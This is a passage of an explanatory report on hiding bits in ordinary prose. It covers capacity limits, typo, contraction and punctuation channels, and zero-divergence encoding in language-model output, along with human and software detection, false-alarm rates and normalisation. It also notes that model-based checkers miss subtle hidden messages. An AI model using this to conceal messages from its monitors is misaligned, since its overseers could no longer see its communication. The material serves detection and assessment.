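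### The square-root law

Someone who needs more than eight letters can write a longer text. The safe payload grows in proportion to the text's length if the sender knows the baseline rates exactly, but more slowly if the sender's model is imperfect. Andrew Ker and colleagues argued in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) that, under the right conditions, the capacity of a single cover is proportional to the square root of its size. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example. At the same risk of detection, a cover four times as large as one that holds y bits can hold only 2y bits, which is half as many bits for its size.

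The reason is that chance variation grows more slowly than a consistent error. Take the writer who contracts 70 per cent of the time, and a sender who makes no attempt to match that rate. The sender writes random bits into some of the sites and leaves the others as they were. At each site that carries a bit, the expected number of short forms falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Meanwhile the writer's own count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 × n) for n independent sites. Suppose the sender is willing to lower the count by half a standard deviation:

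| Sites in the text | Standard deviation of the writer's own count | Sites the sender can fill (about) | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 11 | 11% |
| 400 | 9.2 | 23 | 6% |
| 1,600 | 18.3 | 46 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 45.8 | 115 | 1% |

The last text is 100 times as long as the first but safely carries only ten times as many bits. The limit of half a standard deviation is arbitrary, and a sender willing to risk more could fill more sites, but the payload would still grow with the square root of the text's length.

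A better model raises the payload without changing this pattern. Suppose the sender matches a baseline of 72 per cent when the true rate is 70. Each site then adds an error of 0.02 instead of 0.2, so the sender could fill about 1,150 of the 10,000 sites instead of 115. The sender can use every site in a text with up to about 130 of them, which is about 11,000 words at 12 contraction sites per 1,000 words. The 1,000-word example is well within that limit for contractions, provided the sender knows the rate to within two percentage points. Estimating it that closely would take about 525 earlier sites, or some 44,000 words of the writer's prose, and even then the error would often be larger.

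The limit applies to a whole correspondence, not just a single letter, because the warden can combine the evidence from all the letters. Under the law as stated in *Information Forensics and Security*, a sender with an imperfect model must keep the total payload across n images proportional to √n, or the warden will almost certainly catch him. If ten bits are safe in one letter, 100 letters of the same length can carry about 100 bits in all, or one each.

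Counting changes instead of bits gives a slightly different law. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) reports that a sender can safely alter a number of symbols proportional to √n and hide a message proportional to √n × log n in them. The extra factor arises because the receiver gets the text without added noise. For example, ten typing errors can be placed in 1,000 words in about 2⁷⁸ ways, and twenty errors in 4,000 words in about 2¹⁷⁸ ways. The number of errors doubles, but the payload grows by a factor of 2.3, from about 78 bits to 178, because each error has more possible positions.

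Researchers disagree about how general the law is. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* describes it as valid for any steganographic method, which is too broad because perfectly secure systems are an exception. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", since the proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and some designs allow payloads that grow in direct proportion to the cover. The paper attributes the difference to disagreement about which steganographic methods are realistic.

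*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* says that the law does not apply to perfectly secure systems, but that such systems are unlikely for complex covers such as digital media because neither side knows the source perfectly. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, treats the law as a rule of thumb that holds up well in several settings.

Most of this work concerns images. Wilson contends that the important findings carry over to text, and the argument from chance variation applies to any feature a warden can count. For planning, an assessor can use the entropy total as the limit for one short text and assume that the safe total for a long correspondence grows only with the square root of its length. A sender who knows the writer's habits unusually well may be able to hide more, and a warden who knows those habits only roughly may miss a payload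 above the limit.

### Comparison with synonyms and generated text

Chang and Clark collected published payloads for several methods that alter an existing text. At 20 words per sentence, they convert as follows:

| Method | Bits per sentence | Bits per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes of grammar (Murphy and Vogel) | 0.3 | 15 |
| Deleting unnecessary adjectives | at most about 0.4 | 20 |
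| Other changes of sentence structure | 0.5 to 1.0 | 25 to 50 |
| Synonyms, earlier systems | 0.67 | 34 |
| Synonyms, Chang and Clark | about 2 | 100 |

The corrected example without typing errors comes to 35 bits per 1,000 words, about the same as the earlier synonym systems. Such comparisons are rough because most of the published figures measure how much a system hid in acceptable sentences, rather than how much it could hide without changing the baseline rates. Synonym systems that use block codes choose rare words as readily as common ones, so a strict entropy limit would be lower than their published figures.

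Even the figure of two bits per sentence is uncertain. Chang and Clark's system replaced 152,268 words in 1,000 extracts from the British National Corpus, each about 20,000 bytes long. At one bit per replacement, this is about 45 bits per 1,000 words, less than half the rate that two bits per sentence would give. They call the one-bit calculation a lower bound. Some words in their system carry two bits, and a word that already has the right value carries its bits without being replaced.

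When a language model generates the whole text, the calculation is the same as for a comma, but with thousands of options instead of two. At each step the model gives a probability pᵢ to every token (a word or piece of a word), and the step can hold at most −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. Yan and colleagues list several methods that hide bits without changing these probabilities, which makes the divergence in Cachin's formula zero at every step. One of them, a 2026 method by Yan and Murawaki, uses range coding, a relative of arithmetic coding. In their tests it turned nearly 100 per cent of the available entropy into payload.

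Because the entropy depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, researchers increasingly report what share of the entropy a method uses, rather than bits per word. Yan and colleagues explain that this allows a fair comparison between models. To get bits per word, an assessor has to measure the model's entropy. A thousand English words are roughly 1,300 tokens, so generated text of that length can hold about 1,300 bits if the entropy averages 1 bit per token, and 260 if it averages only 0.2. It would hold less than the 150 bits in the idealised example only if the average fell below about 0.12 bits per token.

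Some older designs reportedly hide far more. Yan and colleagues describe a 2020 system that generates text one character at a time and hides at least one bit in each, or nearly 6,000 bits per 1,000 words. They class it with methods that aim for a large payload rather than those with a proof of security, so the figure isn't comparable with an entropy limit.

A divergence of zero means only that the marked text is indistinguishable from the model's other output. If the warden expects chatbot prose, as he might from a company's automatic replies, the sender knows the cover distribution exactly and the payload can grow in proportion to the text's length. But if the text is supposed to come from a person, the model imitates that person imperfectly. The difference gives the warden more evidence with each letter he reads, even if the hidden bits add none.

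## Testing whether human readers notice

Grosvald and Orgun (2012) point out in *Human- Versus Computer-Generated Text-Based Steganography* that in many settings analysts run statistical tests only on texts that a human reader has already found odd. Anyone assessing a way of hiding bits in prose therefore needs to know how the resulting text strikes ordinary readers.

Readers can notice unusual spelling without suspecting a hidden message. Someone who reads "The centre has painted its theater a darker colour" may miss the mix of British and American spellings, or may see it and decide that the writer is careless or has lived in both countries. Secrecy is lost only if the reader suspects that the spellings carry a message. Most experiments measure whether readers stumble over a variant or think less of the writer, and very few measure suspicion.

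### Typing errors and slips of grammar

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested a widely shared internet message's claim that jumbled words are easy to read. The message, itself written in jumbled spelling, attributed this finding to Cambridge research that did not exist. In the test, 30 students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The altered sentences had two letters swapped in every content word of more than four letters, or about 40 per cent of all words.

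| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | solve the problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | slove the probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | sloev the problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | oslve the rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few of the words. Wrong letters slow reading more than swapped ones do. In earlier work that Rayner and colleagues cite, reading time doubled when "problem" became "pncblem" and quadrupled when it became "fyoblem".

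These figures show how much an error disrupts reading, not whether the reader notices it. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge writes that people are quite often unaware of misspellings inside a word, even though they read more slowly. The Durham experiment measured speed and comprehension, so it can't show whether readers noticed the errors. It also used about twice as many errors as the denser of the two MarkErr samples.

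Readers can miss an error even when they are looking for one. According to *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* (Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2022), people deciding whether a string of words is grammatical are slower and make more mistakes with "the white was cat big", which swapping two words would turn into a correct sentence, than with "the white was cat slowly", which it wouldn't.

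Boland and Queen (2016), in *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, measured what readers think of a writer who makes errors. They asked 83 Americans to imagine being students looking for a housemate and to read 12 short emails from candidates. Each person saw four emails without errors, four with typos such as "abuot", and four with what the researchers call grammos, such as "your" for "you're". Each email with errors had two to four of them. After each email, the readers rated the writer on ten points, such as whether the writer seemed trustworthy or would make a good housemate.

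Three typos lowered the average rating by 0.47 on a seven-point scale, and three grammos lowered it by 0.22. Boland and Queen had expected grammos to lower ratings more, because readers might put them down to ignorance rather than haste. They suggest that readers overlook grammos more often because a grammo such as "your" for "you're" is a familiar word, unlike "abuot". Typos were also easier to spot in an editing task from their earlier research. This gives some support to MarkErr's preference for typos that are dictionary words, though readers may also overlook "your" because it sounds like "you're", and "mane" doesn't sound like "many".

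At the end, Boland and Queen asked whether the readers had noticed any grammatical errors, and 81 per cent said yes. The other 19 per cent had also read eight altered emails, which contained about two dozen errors in total. Some may have seen the typos but not counted them as grammatical errors. Age, education and time spent reading for pleasure made no difference to how harshly people reacted, but personality did. Extraverts were more lenient about both typos and grammos, and less agreeable people were harder on grammos. If an assessor tests a text on only two or three colleagues, their reactions may therefore depend more on their personalities than on the text.

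Hiding more bits in misspellings takes more errors, which lower readers' trust in the writer. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts* reports that each further error reduces trust by about as much as the one before. But readers may trust a writer less without suspecting a hidden message. If they blame the errors on haste, that suits the sender, unless the text was also meant to impress them.

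### A full stop in a chat

Correct punctuation can also affect how readers see a writer. In *Texting insincerely* (2015), Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues showed 126 students short exchanges in which one person made an offer and the other accepted with a brief reply, such as "Okay", with or without a full stop. The students rated replies with the full stop as less sincere when the exchange looked like text messages, but the full stop made no difference when it looked like handwritten notes.

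A sender could use the final full stop as a carrier site in a note without the recipient noticing, but in a chat the recipient might read it as a sign of annoyance. According to *Text messages that end in a period seen as less sincere* (2015), a news report on the study, the same group found in follow-up work that an exclamation mark made a reply seem more sincere. Both the full stop in a chat and the exclamation mark change what the message conveys, so neither meets the definition of a carrier site, even though the words stay the same.

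The students judged strangers in invented exchanges. Celia Klin, one of the researchers, says in a Binghamton University release that future work should imitate real texting more closely and look at how well the two people know each other. Someone whose friend has always typed full stops presumably reads nothing into them but would notice a change of habit, which the experiment didn't test.

### Readers who recognise model prose

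Some readers can recognise a whole style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, mixed non-fiction articles from American publications with model-written articles on the same titles, in batches of 30 each. Four people who didn't write with language models flagged 56.7 per cent of the model articles in the first batch as machine-written, and about 52 per cent of the human ones. This is close to guessing, but they rated their confidence at four out of five. Five people who often wrote or edited with models flagged 92.7 per cent of the model articles and 3.3 per cent of the human ones. Across five batches, 300 articles in total, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

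The five explained each decision in writing. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1 per cent of the explanations, sentence structure in 35.9 per cent, and grammar and punctuation in 24.8 per cent. A style channel would alter these features. Contractions misled one of the five, who took informal language as a sign of a human writer. This reader caught 93.3 per cent of the articles in the previous batch, but only 16.7 per cent of those by o1-Pro, which used many contractions and colloquialisms. The rate fell to zero when the researchers told o1-Pro which signs to avoid.

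Those models are now old, but a recent test with a Claude model gave a similar result. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader studied a summary of how human and generated introductions to research papers tend to differ, then judged 120 introductions one at a time. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six human introductions for generated ones and six generated introductions for human ones. This shows that a reader with good instructions can often tell the two apart, but a test of one reader can't show how common that skill is.

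The cues readers rely on change quickly. The five readers in Russell and colleagues' study treated dashes as a mark of human writing because they thought models avoided them. Many readers now think the opposite. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, calls the long dash an informal hallmark of model prose, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) traces its rise in American congressional press releases. Both explain the association by the fact that most keyboards have no key for the long dash, so a person has to take some trouble to type one, while a model can produce it as easily as a comma.

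The dash is a poor guide to who wrote a particular text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that Llama used none, while GPT-4.1 used about seven per 1,000 words in long answers even after an instruction to avoid them. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tried to tell machine translations of fiction from human ones. They used popular theories about machine writing, including the belief that long dashes are "a classic sign of AI", to explain five correct guesses and five wrong ones.

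A reader's mistaken belief can still expose a sender. Few readers used to notice whether a writer set off an aside with dashes, commas or brackets. Some readers now stop at every long dash to ask whether a machine wrote the sentence, so they give that carrier site more attention than the rest of the page. They suspect the author, not a hidden message, but they may go on to read the text more closely.

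### Readers and hidden bits

No published study appears to have tested whether readers notice bits hidden in spelling, punctuation, contractions, typing errors or sentence length. Murphy and Vogel's trial tested only small changes in syntax, and Bender, Gruhl and colleagues gave their warning about inconsistent punctuation as an opinion.

Researchers who do use human readers mostly ask them about the quality of the text. For *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), a system that hides bits in generated text, ten people rated samples for fluency, coherence and faithfulness to a reference text, but not for whether anything looked suspicious. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) reports that such evaluations differ widely from paper to paper and that the field has no standard definition of what human readers should fail to notice.

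The closest evidence for style comes from Chang and Clark's work on synonyms. They made two altered versions of each of 60 sentences from a BBC business blog. In one, their system replaced about two words per sentence. In the other, the same number of words were replaced at random. Thirty native speakers rated the sentences from 1 (poor English) to 4 (perfect English). A Latin square design divided the judges into three groups of ten so that each judge saw exactly one version of every sentence.

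The originals scored 3.67 on average, the system's sentences 3.33 and the random ones 2.82. The system turned "big companies" into "large companies", while the random method produced "self-aggrandizing companies". To make the test harder, Chang and Clark used the least suitable synonym that their system would still accept. The readers noticed a difference that was too large to be due to chance.

The scores may not carry over to commas and contractions. Ratings of single sentences would probably drop less, because "do not" and "don't" are usually both right, whereas a synonym can be slightly wrong for its sentence. Changes to spelling and punctuation are a problem when they are inconsistent, which shows only over a longer stretch of text. Chang and Clark say that even a natural sentence can raise suspicion if its words stand out from the rest of the paragraph. They didn't ask the judges to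 spot changes, since a judge might pick out a word simply because he or she would have chosen a different one.

Grosvald and Orgun did test whether readers became suspicious. They compared Lunabel, a program that swaps words in an existing text, with Neko, which gives a person a list of words to use in a fixed order in a new text. In a first test, 31 students rated how natural each text seemed on a seven-point scale. Ordinary texts scored 5.55, Neko's 5.42 and Lunabel's 4.58. One Lunabel text said that the dinosaurs had died out "65 million things ago".

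For the second test, they invented users and posted messages of both kinds in two busy internet discussion groups, where nobody knew that an experiment was going on. They sorted the replies into four levels:

1. The reply deals only with the content.
2. It remarks on odd English.
3. It suggests that a computer wrote or altered the text.
4. It suggests that the text hides a message.

Nobody who replied to the Neko posts mentioned the language. Several people commented on the English in the Lunabel posts, and two guessed that a computer was involved, perhaps in a word game or a machine translation. Nobody suggested a hidden message, though there was one, which gave a meeting time and offered a prize for breaking the code.

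This is weak evidence in a sender's favor, because people who suspect something don't always say so in public, and nobody knows how many people read the posts without replying. The groups' members also varied in their command of English, which made odd phrasing easier to excuse.

An informal quiz tested readers who did know what to look for. In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke showed website visitors three answers to each of ten questions, one of which carried a watermark in the model's choice of words. Guessing would get an average of 3.33 right. The first 278 people averaged 3.92, but the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked A scored six. After Goedecke reshuffled the options, 73 people averaged 3.4. This supports his claim that readers can't see this kind of watermark, but it doesn't apply to marks made by misspelling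 words.

### A fair test

An assessor who wants to know whether readers notice a particular channel has to test it. The marked and unmarked texts should come from the same writer and genre, and be about equally long, because readers may prefer a text for being short. In *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021), the raters strongly favoured shorter texts whatever the researchers had done to them. The texts should also be whole letters or pages, so that readers have enough text to notice inconsistencies.

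Each reader should judge one text at a time because, as *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) notes, a real reader never has two versions of a paragraph to compare. The exception is a leaker who obtains a second copy of the same document. With a Latin square like Chang and Clark's, each text appears in both marked and unmarked form, but no reader sees both. The order should be random, and readers shouldn't know how many texts are marked.

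The assessor needs two groups of readers, one that knows nothing about the channel and one that knows the method, because testing each group answers a different question. Readers in the first group should have an ordinary reason to read the text, such as having to reply to an email. Afterwards the assessor asks them whether they noticed anything unusual about the writing, and only then whether they think it might contain a hidden message. The second question reveals the purpose of the test, so each of these readers can judge only one text.

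The second group represents a warden who knows the method but not the key. These readers learn, for instance, that some of the letters hide bits in optional commas and contractions, and they get samples of the writer's ordinary prose. Each reader can then judge many texts.

The results should list hits (marked texts that readers flag) separately from false alarms (unmarked texts that they flag), because the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study flagged human articles nearly as often as model ones. A human warden's usefulness also depends on the false-alarm rate. If ten letters in 1,000 are marked, a reader who does as well as the study's five experienced readers, with 92.7 per cent hits and 3.3 per cent false alarms, will flag about nine marked letters and 33 unmarked ones.

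### How many judgements are enough

A small test can't reliably detect a slight ability to tell marked texts from unmarked ones. If half the texts are marked, someone who guesses will get at least 12 out of 20 right about one time in four. So 60 per cent correct in 20 judgements doesn't show that a reader can tell them apart.

The number needed follows from how much scores vary by chance. In n judgements, a guesser averages 0.5n correct answers with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. By the usual convention, a score counts as better than guessing if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above that average, or 0.5n + 0.98√n. A reader who is really right 60 per cent of the time averages 0.6n, with a standard deviation of 0.49√n. To pass the threshold in four tests out of five, her average must lie 0.84 of her own standard deviations above it, which is 0.41√n. This gives

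0.6n = 0.5n + 0.98√n + 0.41√n

so 0.1n = 1.39√n, and n is about 194. The same calculation for other levels of ability gives:

| True share of correct judgements | Judgements needed (about) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

These numbers assume that the judgements are independent. If 20 readers judge ten texts each, a sharp-eyed reader will tend to be right on all ten, so her answers add less information than answers from ten different people. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per reader and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reader. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the test needs about 370 judgements. The test also needs varied texts, because one clumsy sentence in a text that everybody reads can produce a high score.

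A score near 50 per cent doesn't prove that readers can't detect the channel. If they get exactly half of 200 judgements right, their true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 43 to 57 per cent. For readers who don't know about the channel, the relevant count is how many suspect a message, and it will often be zero. If none of n readers suspects anything, the true rate of suspicion could still be as high as about 3/n. For 100 readers that is about 3 per cent, which would mean about 30 suspicious readers on a mailing list of 1,000.

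## Testing whether software notices

Readers don't normally count the commas in a letter, so they may notice nothing odd about it. Software can count the commas in a whole correspondence in seconds, and the simplest test requires only the letter itself.

### Mixed conventions

A consistency test checks whether a document uses both forms of a pair where people normally settle on one. For spelling, a program searches the document for every word on a list of British and American spellings and reports whether it finds some of each. If a sender hides random bits in five such words, 30 of the 32 possible patterns mix the two spellings, so the test catches the sender about 94 per cent of the time. With ten words, it fails once in 512 times. The key gives no protection, because the test doesn't depend on which words carry bits or which spelling stands for 1.

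Writers who are hiding nothing also mix spellings, because they quote, paste text and write with colleagues from other countries. Canadians normally write "colour" and "centre" but also "tire" and "analyze", so a program that simply sorts spellings into British and American would flag a good deal of Canadian prose. The program should skip quotations and names, and use a spelling list that fits the writer's country. The same word spelled both ways, such as "colour" on one page and "color" on the next, is better evidence of hidden bits than "colour" beside "analyze", since no national standard explains it.

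The test also works on other choices that a writer or word processor usually makes once for a whole document, such as -ise or -ize, one or two spaces after a full stop, and straight or curly apostrophes. A check for mixed apostrophes would have revealed the marks in the songs at Genius. The test fails if a leak tracer follows the same conventions throughout each copy and varies them only between copies.

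### Unusual rates

Contractions need a different test, because many writers mix the long and short forms. Here the program compares proportions. Take again the writer who contracts at 70 per cent of sites, a rate that a sender's unshaped bits bring down to about 50 per cent. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a rate. For a text with n sites, the gap between the two rates, in standard errors, is

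z = (0.7 − 0.5) / √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) ≈ 0.44√n

With 12 sites, z is 1.5. The writer would average 8.4 short forms and the sender six, but about 12 per cent of the writer's own texts would have six or fewer. With 50 sites, z is 3.1, and the sender would average 25 short forms. Only about one in 400 of the writer's own texts would have that few.

The sender's count varies by chance too, so some texts with hidden bits will look normal. If the warden wants to flag no more than 1 per cent of innocent texts, the test performs as follows:

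| Sites | Flag a text with at most | Innocent texts flagged | Texts with hidden bits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 short forms | 0.9% | 19% |
| 50 | 26 short forms | 0.6% | 66% |
| 100 | 58 short forms | 0.7% | 96% |

At 12 sites per 1,000 words, a text needs about 8,300 words to contain 100 sites. The table also assumes that the warden knows the writer's usual rate of 70 per cent exactly. If he has estimated it from only 50 earlier sites, the estimate is also subject to chance variation, and the gap at 50 sites shrinks from 3.1 standard errors to 2.2. With no earlier texts, he can only compare the letter with other people's letters. Some people nearly always use contractions and others hardly ever do, so a rate of 50 per cent is not unusual.

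A sender who shapes the payload to match the writer's baseline rate passes this test however long the text is, because counting more sites then gives the warden no more evidence.

He can still check which phrases are contracted. Suppose the writer contracts "do not" and "it is" 95 per cent of the time and other phrases 45 per cent of the time, and the text has 25 places for each kind. A sender who contracts 70 per cent of both kinds matches the writer's total, but contracts only about 17 or 18 of the 25 cases of "do not" and "it is", where the writer would contract about 24. That gap is more than five standard errors, so counting each phrase separately can expose a sender whom the overall count misses.

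Software can also check how often neighbouring sites have the same form. For the writer whose contractions come in runs, 79 per cent of neighbouring pairs match, compared with 58 per cent for a sender who reproduces the overall rate but ignores the runs. Fifty sites make 49 pairs, so the writer would average about 39 matches and the sender about 28. The gap is about three standard deviations, nearly the same as in the rate test on unshaped bits.

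The warden can also combine letters. Nine letters with 12 sites each give him 108 sites, which raises z for unshaped bits from 1.5 to 4.5. He is then testing whether the writer has hidden anything at all, rather than which letter carries a payload. Wilson argues that software has an advantage here because it can compare each new message with all of the user's earlier ones, which is too much for a human censor to keep track of.

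### Authorship analysis as a detector

All these counts depend on the warden choosing the right feature, but authorship analysis uses many features at once. Authorship verification software judges whether the same person wrote two texts, so a warden can use it to compare a suspicious letter with earlier ones. Style-change detection looks for the places in a single document where the author changes. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) describes style-change detection as the only way to detect plagiarism without comparison texts, and a warden with a single document has none either.

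PAN, a workshop series on the forensic analysis of text, has run competitions on such problems since 2007. In the 2025 competition on style changes, twelve teams had to decide whether the author changed between each pair of neighbouring sentences. The organisers assembled the documents from Reddit posts about world news, politics, history and legal advice. The easy documents cover several topics, so a change of subject often indicates a change of author. In the hard ones, every sentence is on the same topic and the authors' styles are similar.

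According to *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025), early entrants measured vocabulary, grammar and text structure and gave the results to a classifier, while most of the recent ones fine-tune a language model on the training texts. The best result on the easy documents still came from a team that used traditional measures, combined with a map of which words and parts of speech follow each other.

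*OpenFact at PAN 2025* (Księżniak, Węcel and Sawiński, 2025) tested whether changes of author coincide with changes in the use of question marks, exclamation marks, quotation marks, ellipses and words in capitals. On the medium and hard documents, all five showed a statistically significant link. The team then trained language models to recognise one of these features before training them to find changes of author. On hard documents, initial training on question marks raised the F1 score from 0.71 to 0.77 in the team's own test. The score also rose for pairs of sentences without any question marks, so this training apparently improved more than the recognition of question marks. It made almost no difference on easy documents, and small changes to the training sometimes made the results much worse.

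A sender would use marks that the writer is free to include or leave out, such as optional commas, rather than these marks. Whether to use a question mark, for example, usually depends on whether the sentence is a question.

Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, combined two language models and slightly improved on the best competition results for medium and hard documents. They also tried their system on the new PAN data for 2026, which consist of fan fiction, stories that reuse characters and settings from existing works:

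| System and texts | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no change", Reddit | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |
| Księżniak and colleagues, Reddit | 0.919 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Best 2025 entry at each level, Reddit | 0.959 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Sung and colleagues, Reddit | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Sung and colleagues, fan fiction | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for sentence boundaries where the author changes and one for boundaries where the author stays the same. In the hard training documents, the author changes at only about 17 per cent of the boundaries. If a system with a score of 0.83 misses as many changes as it wrongly reports, about 28 per cent of its alarms are false, and it flags about 6 per cent of the boundaries where the author stays the same. At that rate, a letter of 100 sentences by one person would set off about six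 false alarms.

Results fell on fan fiction even though the new collection has about ten times as many sentences. Sung and colleagues tuned their system on the same fan fiction texts they used to score it, so the true figures may be even lower. They suspect that systems did well on Reddit partly by learning which transition words tend to appear when the author changes, rather than the authors' styles.

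Accuracy also varied by genre in a separate test. The best score was 0.91 on posts from a science and technology forum but only 0.69 on instructions, where standard wording limits personal style. A warden using such software will therefore probably get less accurate results on manuals and official forms than on chat.

A style anomaly means that a passage differs from its surroundings, or a letter from the writer's earlier letters. An editor may have corrected half the document, the writer may have a new phone with a different spelling checker, or a language model may have written part of the text. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* reports that software using measures of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation could classify texts of only ten sentences by origin, with a correlation of up to 0.87 between its answers and the truth. The language models it tested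 are now old, but an anomaly may well show only that the writer had help from a chatbot. The software also doesn't recover any payload, so an anomaly justifies a closer look but can't by itself support an accusation.

A letter can contain hidden bits and still look normal to style-change detection, which looks for places where the style changes. Bits spread evenly over the letter create no such place, though one might appear if the sender hid bits on the first page but not the second. Comparing the letter with the sender's earlier ones is more promising, but only if the software measures the features that the sender altered.

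### Detectors trained on examples

Trained steganalysis learns from examples, so the warden doesn't have to choose which features to test. Because he knows the hiding method, he can make these examples without the sender's key. He hides random payloads in ordinary texts using keys of his own, then trains a classifier to distinguish the altered texts from the originals.

Wilson calls the lack of proper security tests in this field "an inexcusable flaw" and says many designers assume that fluent text is secure. To test his own system, which rephrases tweets, he built an automated attack that measures 203 features, some about how probable the wording is and others about the paraphrases the system could have used. The attack pools a user's tweets and is given all the possible changes. It was powerful until Wilson redesigned the system to prefer the least detectable changes. After that, neither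 the attack nor human judges could reliably find the hidden messages. A detection rate can therefore go out of date when the sender's method improves, even if the messages are still hidden in the same kind of text.

Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detection methods, all of them neural networks from about 2019 onwards, so their review does not cover simple counts of spellings and contractions. Methods that use BERT, an older language model that turns text into numerical features, have gradually come to dominate. The methods are usually tested on film reviews, tweets and news articles.

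Much of this work targets generated text. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new ways of generating text date from 2019 and 2020, so getting past one of them is weak evidence that a new system would get past a current detector. Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security evaluations among the field's open problems.

Yan and colleagues found only five detectors suited to large language models, two from 2024, two from 2025 and one from 2026. One of the earliest gives ChatGPT a few examples and needs no further training, while the other four fine-tune a model. In 2025, Tang and colleagues used a model both to generate an answer and to classify the text. Wang and colleagues added a database of common-sense knowledge for judging social media posts. Yan and colleagues did not run the detectors on a common test, so we can't tell from their review which works best.

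Nobody appears to have published a detection rate for any of these five on spelling, punctuation or typing errors. Yan and colleagues say that statistical tests can detect changes to spacing, punctuation or fonts, but the 2007 study they cite for this is about font formats. A network trained on generated text detects unusual sequences of words, which is only weak evidence that it would detect missing commas.

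To measure how detectable a style channel is, an assessor will have to train and test a detector on it. The marked texts should carry payloads of different sizes. The marked and unmarked versions of a letter should both go in the training set or both in the test set, because otherwise the network may recognise a letter it has already seen and score well without detecting the hidden bits. The test set should also come from writers who don't appear in the training set, unless the real warden would have earlier letters from the people he is watching.

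In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) announced a new competition in which teams add watermarks to existing texts and the organisers judge, among other things, how inconspicuous the marks are. This may produce more public results on existing texts. Language models can also check other models' text for hidden messages, but they detect crude schemes more reliably than subtle ones, so a text may contain a hidden message even if they find none.

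### False alarms and base rates

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but on a million innocent messages it gives 10,000 alarms. Suppose that another 100 messages do carry a payload and the detector finds 90 of them. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is then correct:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
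| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Published accuracy figures tend to obscure this problem because researchers often test on equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds would raise 50,000 false alarms on the same million messages. A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to confirm. To be reasonably sure that the rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent, an assessor would have to run the detector on about 30,000 unmarked texts without a false alarm.

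Running many tests produces more false alarms. If a program checks 20 unrelated features and each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent texts, about 18 per cent of innocent texts will fail at least one check. The warden should choose the features in advance or set a stricter threshold for each.

People can check the software's alarms but not all the traffic. Wilson found that a person needed about 36 seconds to judge a tweet. At 6,000 tweets per second, the rate he gives for 2016, checking all of Twitter would have taken about 600,000 people working eight-hour days. Checking 10,000 alarms would take one person 100 hours. Some censors seem to work in two stages. Wilson describes a 2013 study of the Chinese site Sina Weibo, which found that certain keywords delayed a post. The researchers believed the delay gave staff time to read it.

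The second check should use different evidence from the first. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent messages and catches 90 per cent of those with hidden bits, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it cuts the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keeps 81 of the 90 correct ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then right. But if both checks count commas, an innocent writer who uses commas unusually will fail both, so the second check will remove almost no false alarms.

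The writer's earlier letters are often the best way to check an alarm. If they have the same odd rate of contractions, a habit probably caused the alarm, unless the hidden correspondence is just as old. Comparing different recipients' copies of a document can reveal a fingerprint, and drafts may show someone changing "don't" to "do not" and back for no visible reason. The warden can also try decoding the sites in order with a suspected code, which would produce readable words if the payload is unencrypted.

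Pooling also reduces the number of false alarms. If the million messages come from 10,000 people who wrote 100 each, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of people raises 100 false alarms instead of 10,000, and it bases each decision on 100 messages rather than one. A warden who can't investigate even that many people may prefer to normalise everybody's messages, which can destroy a payload that nobody has detected.

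## Rewriting a text to remove hidden bits

The censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram didn't have to know whether it contained a code. His change removed any signal in the word "dead" but kept the message's ordinary meaning. However, the reply that Anderson and Petitcolas quote, "is father dead or deceased?", shows that the receiver noticed something wrong. It also gave the censor evidence of a code, since a family without one would hardly have asked.

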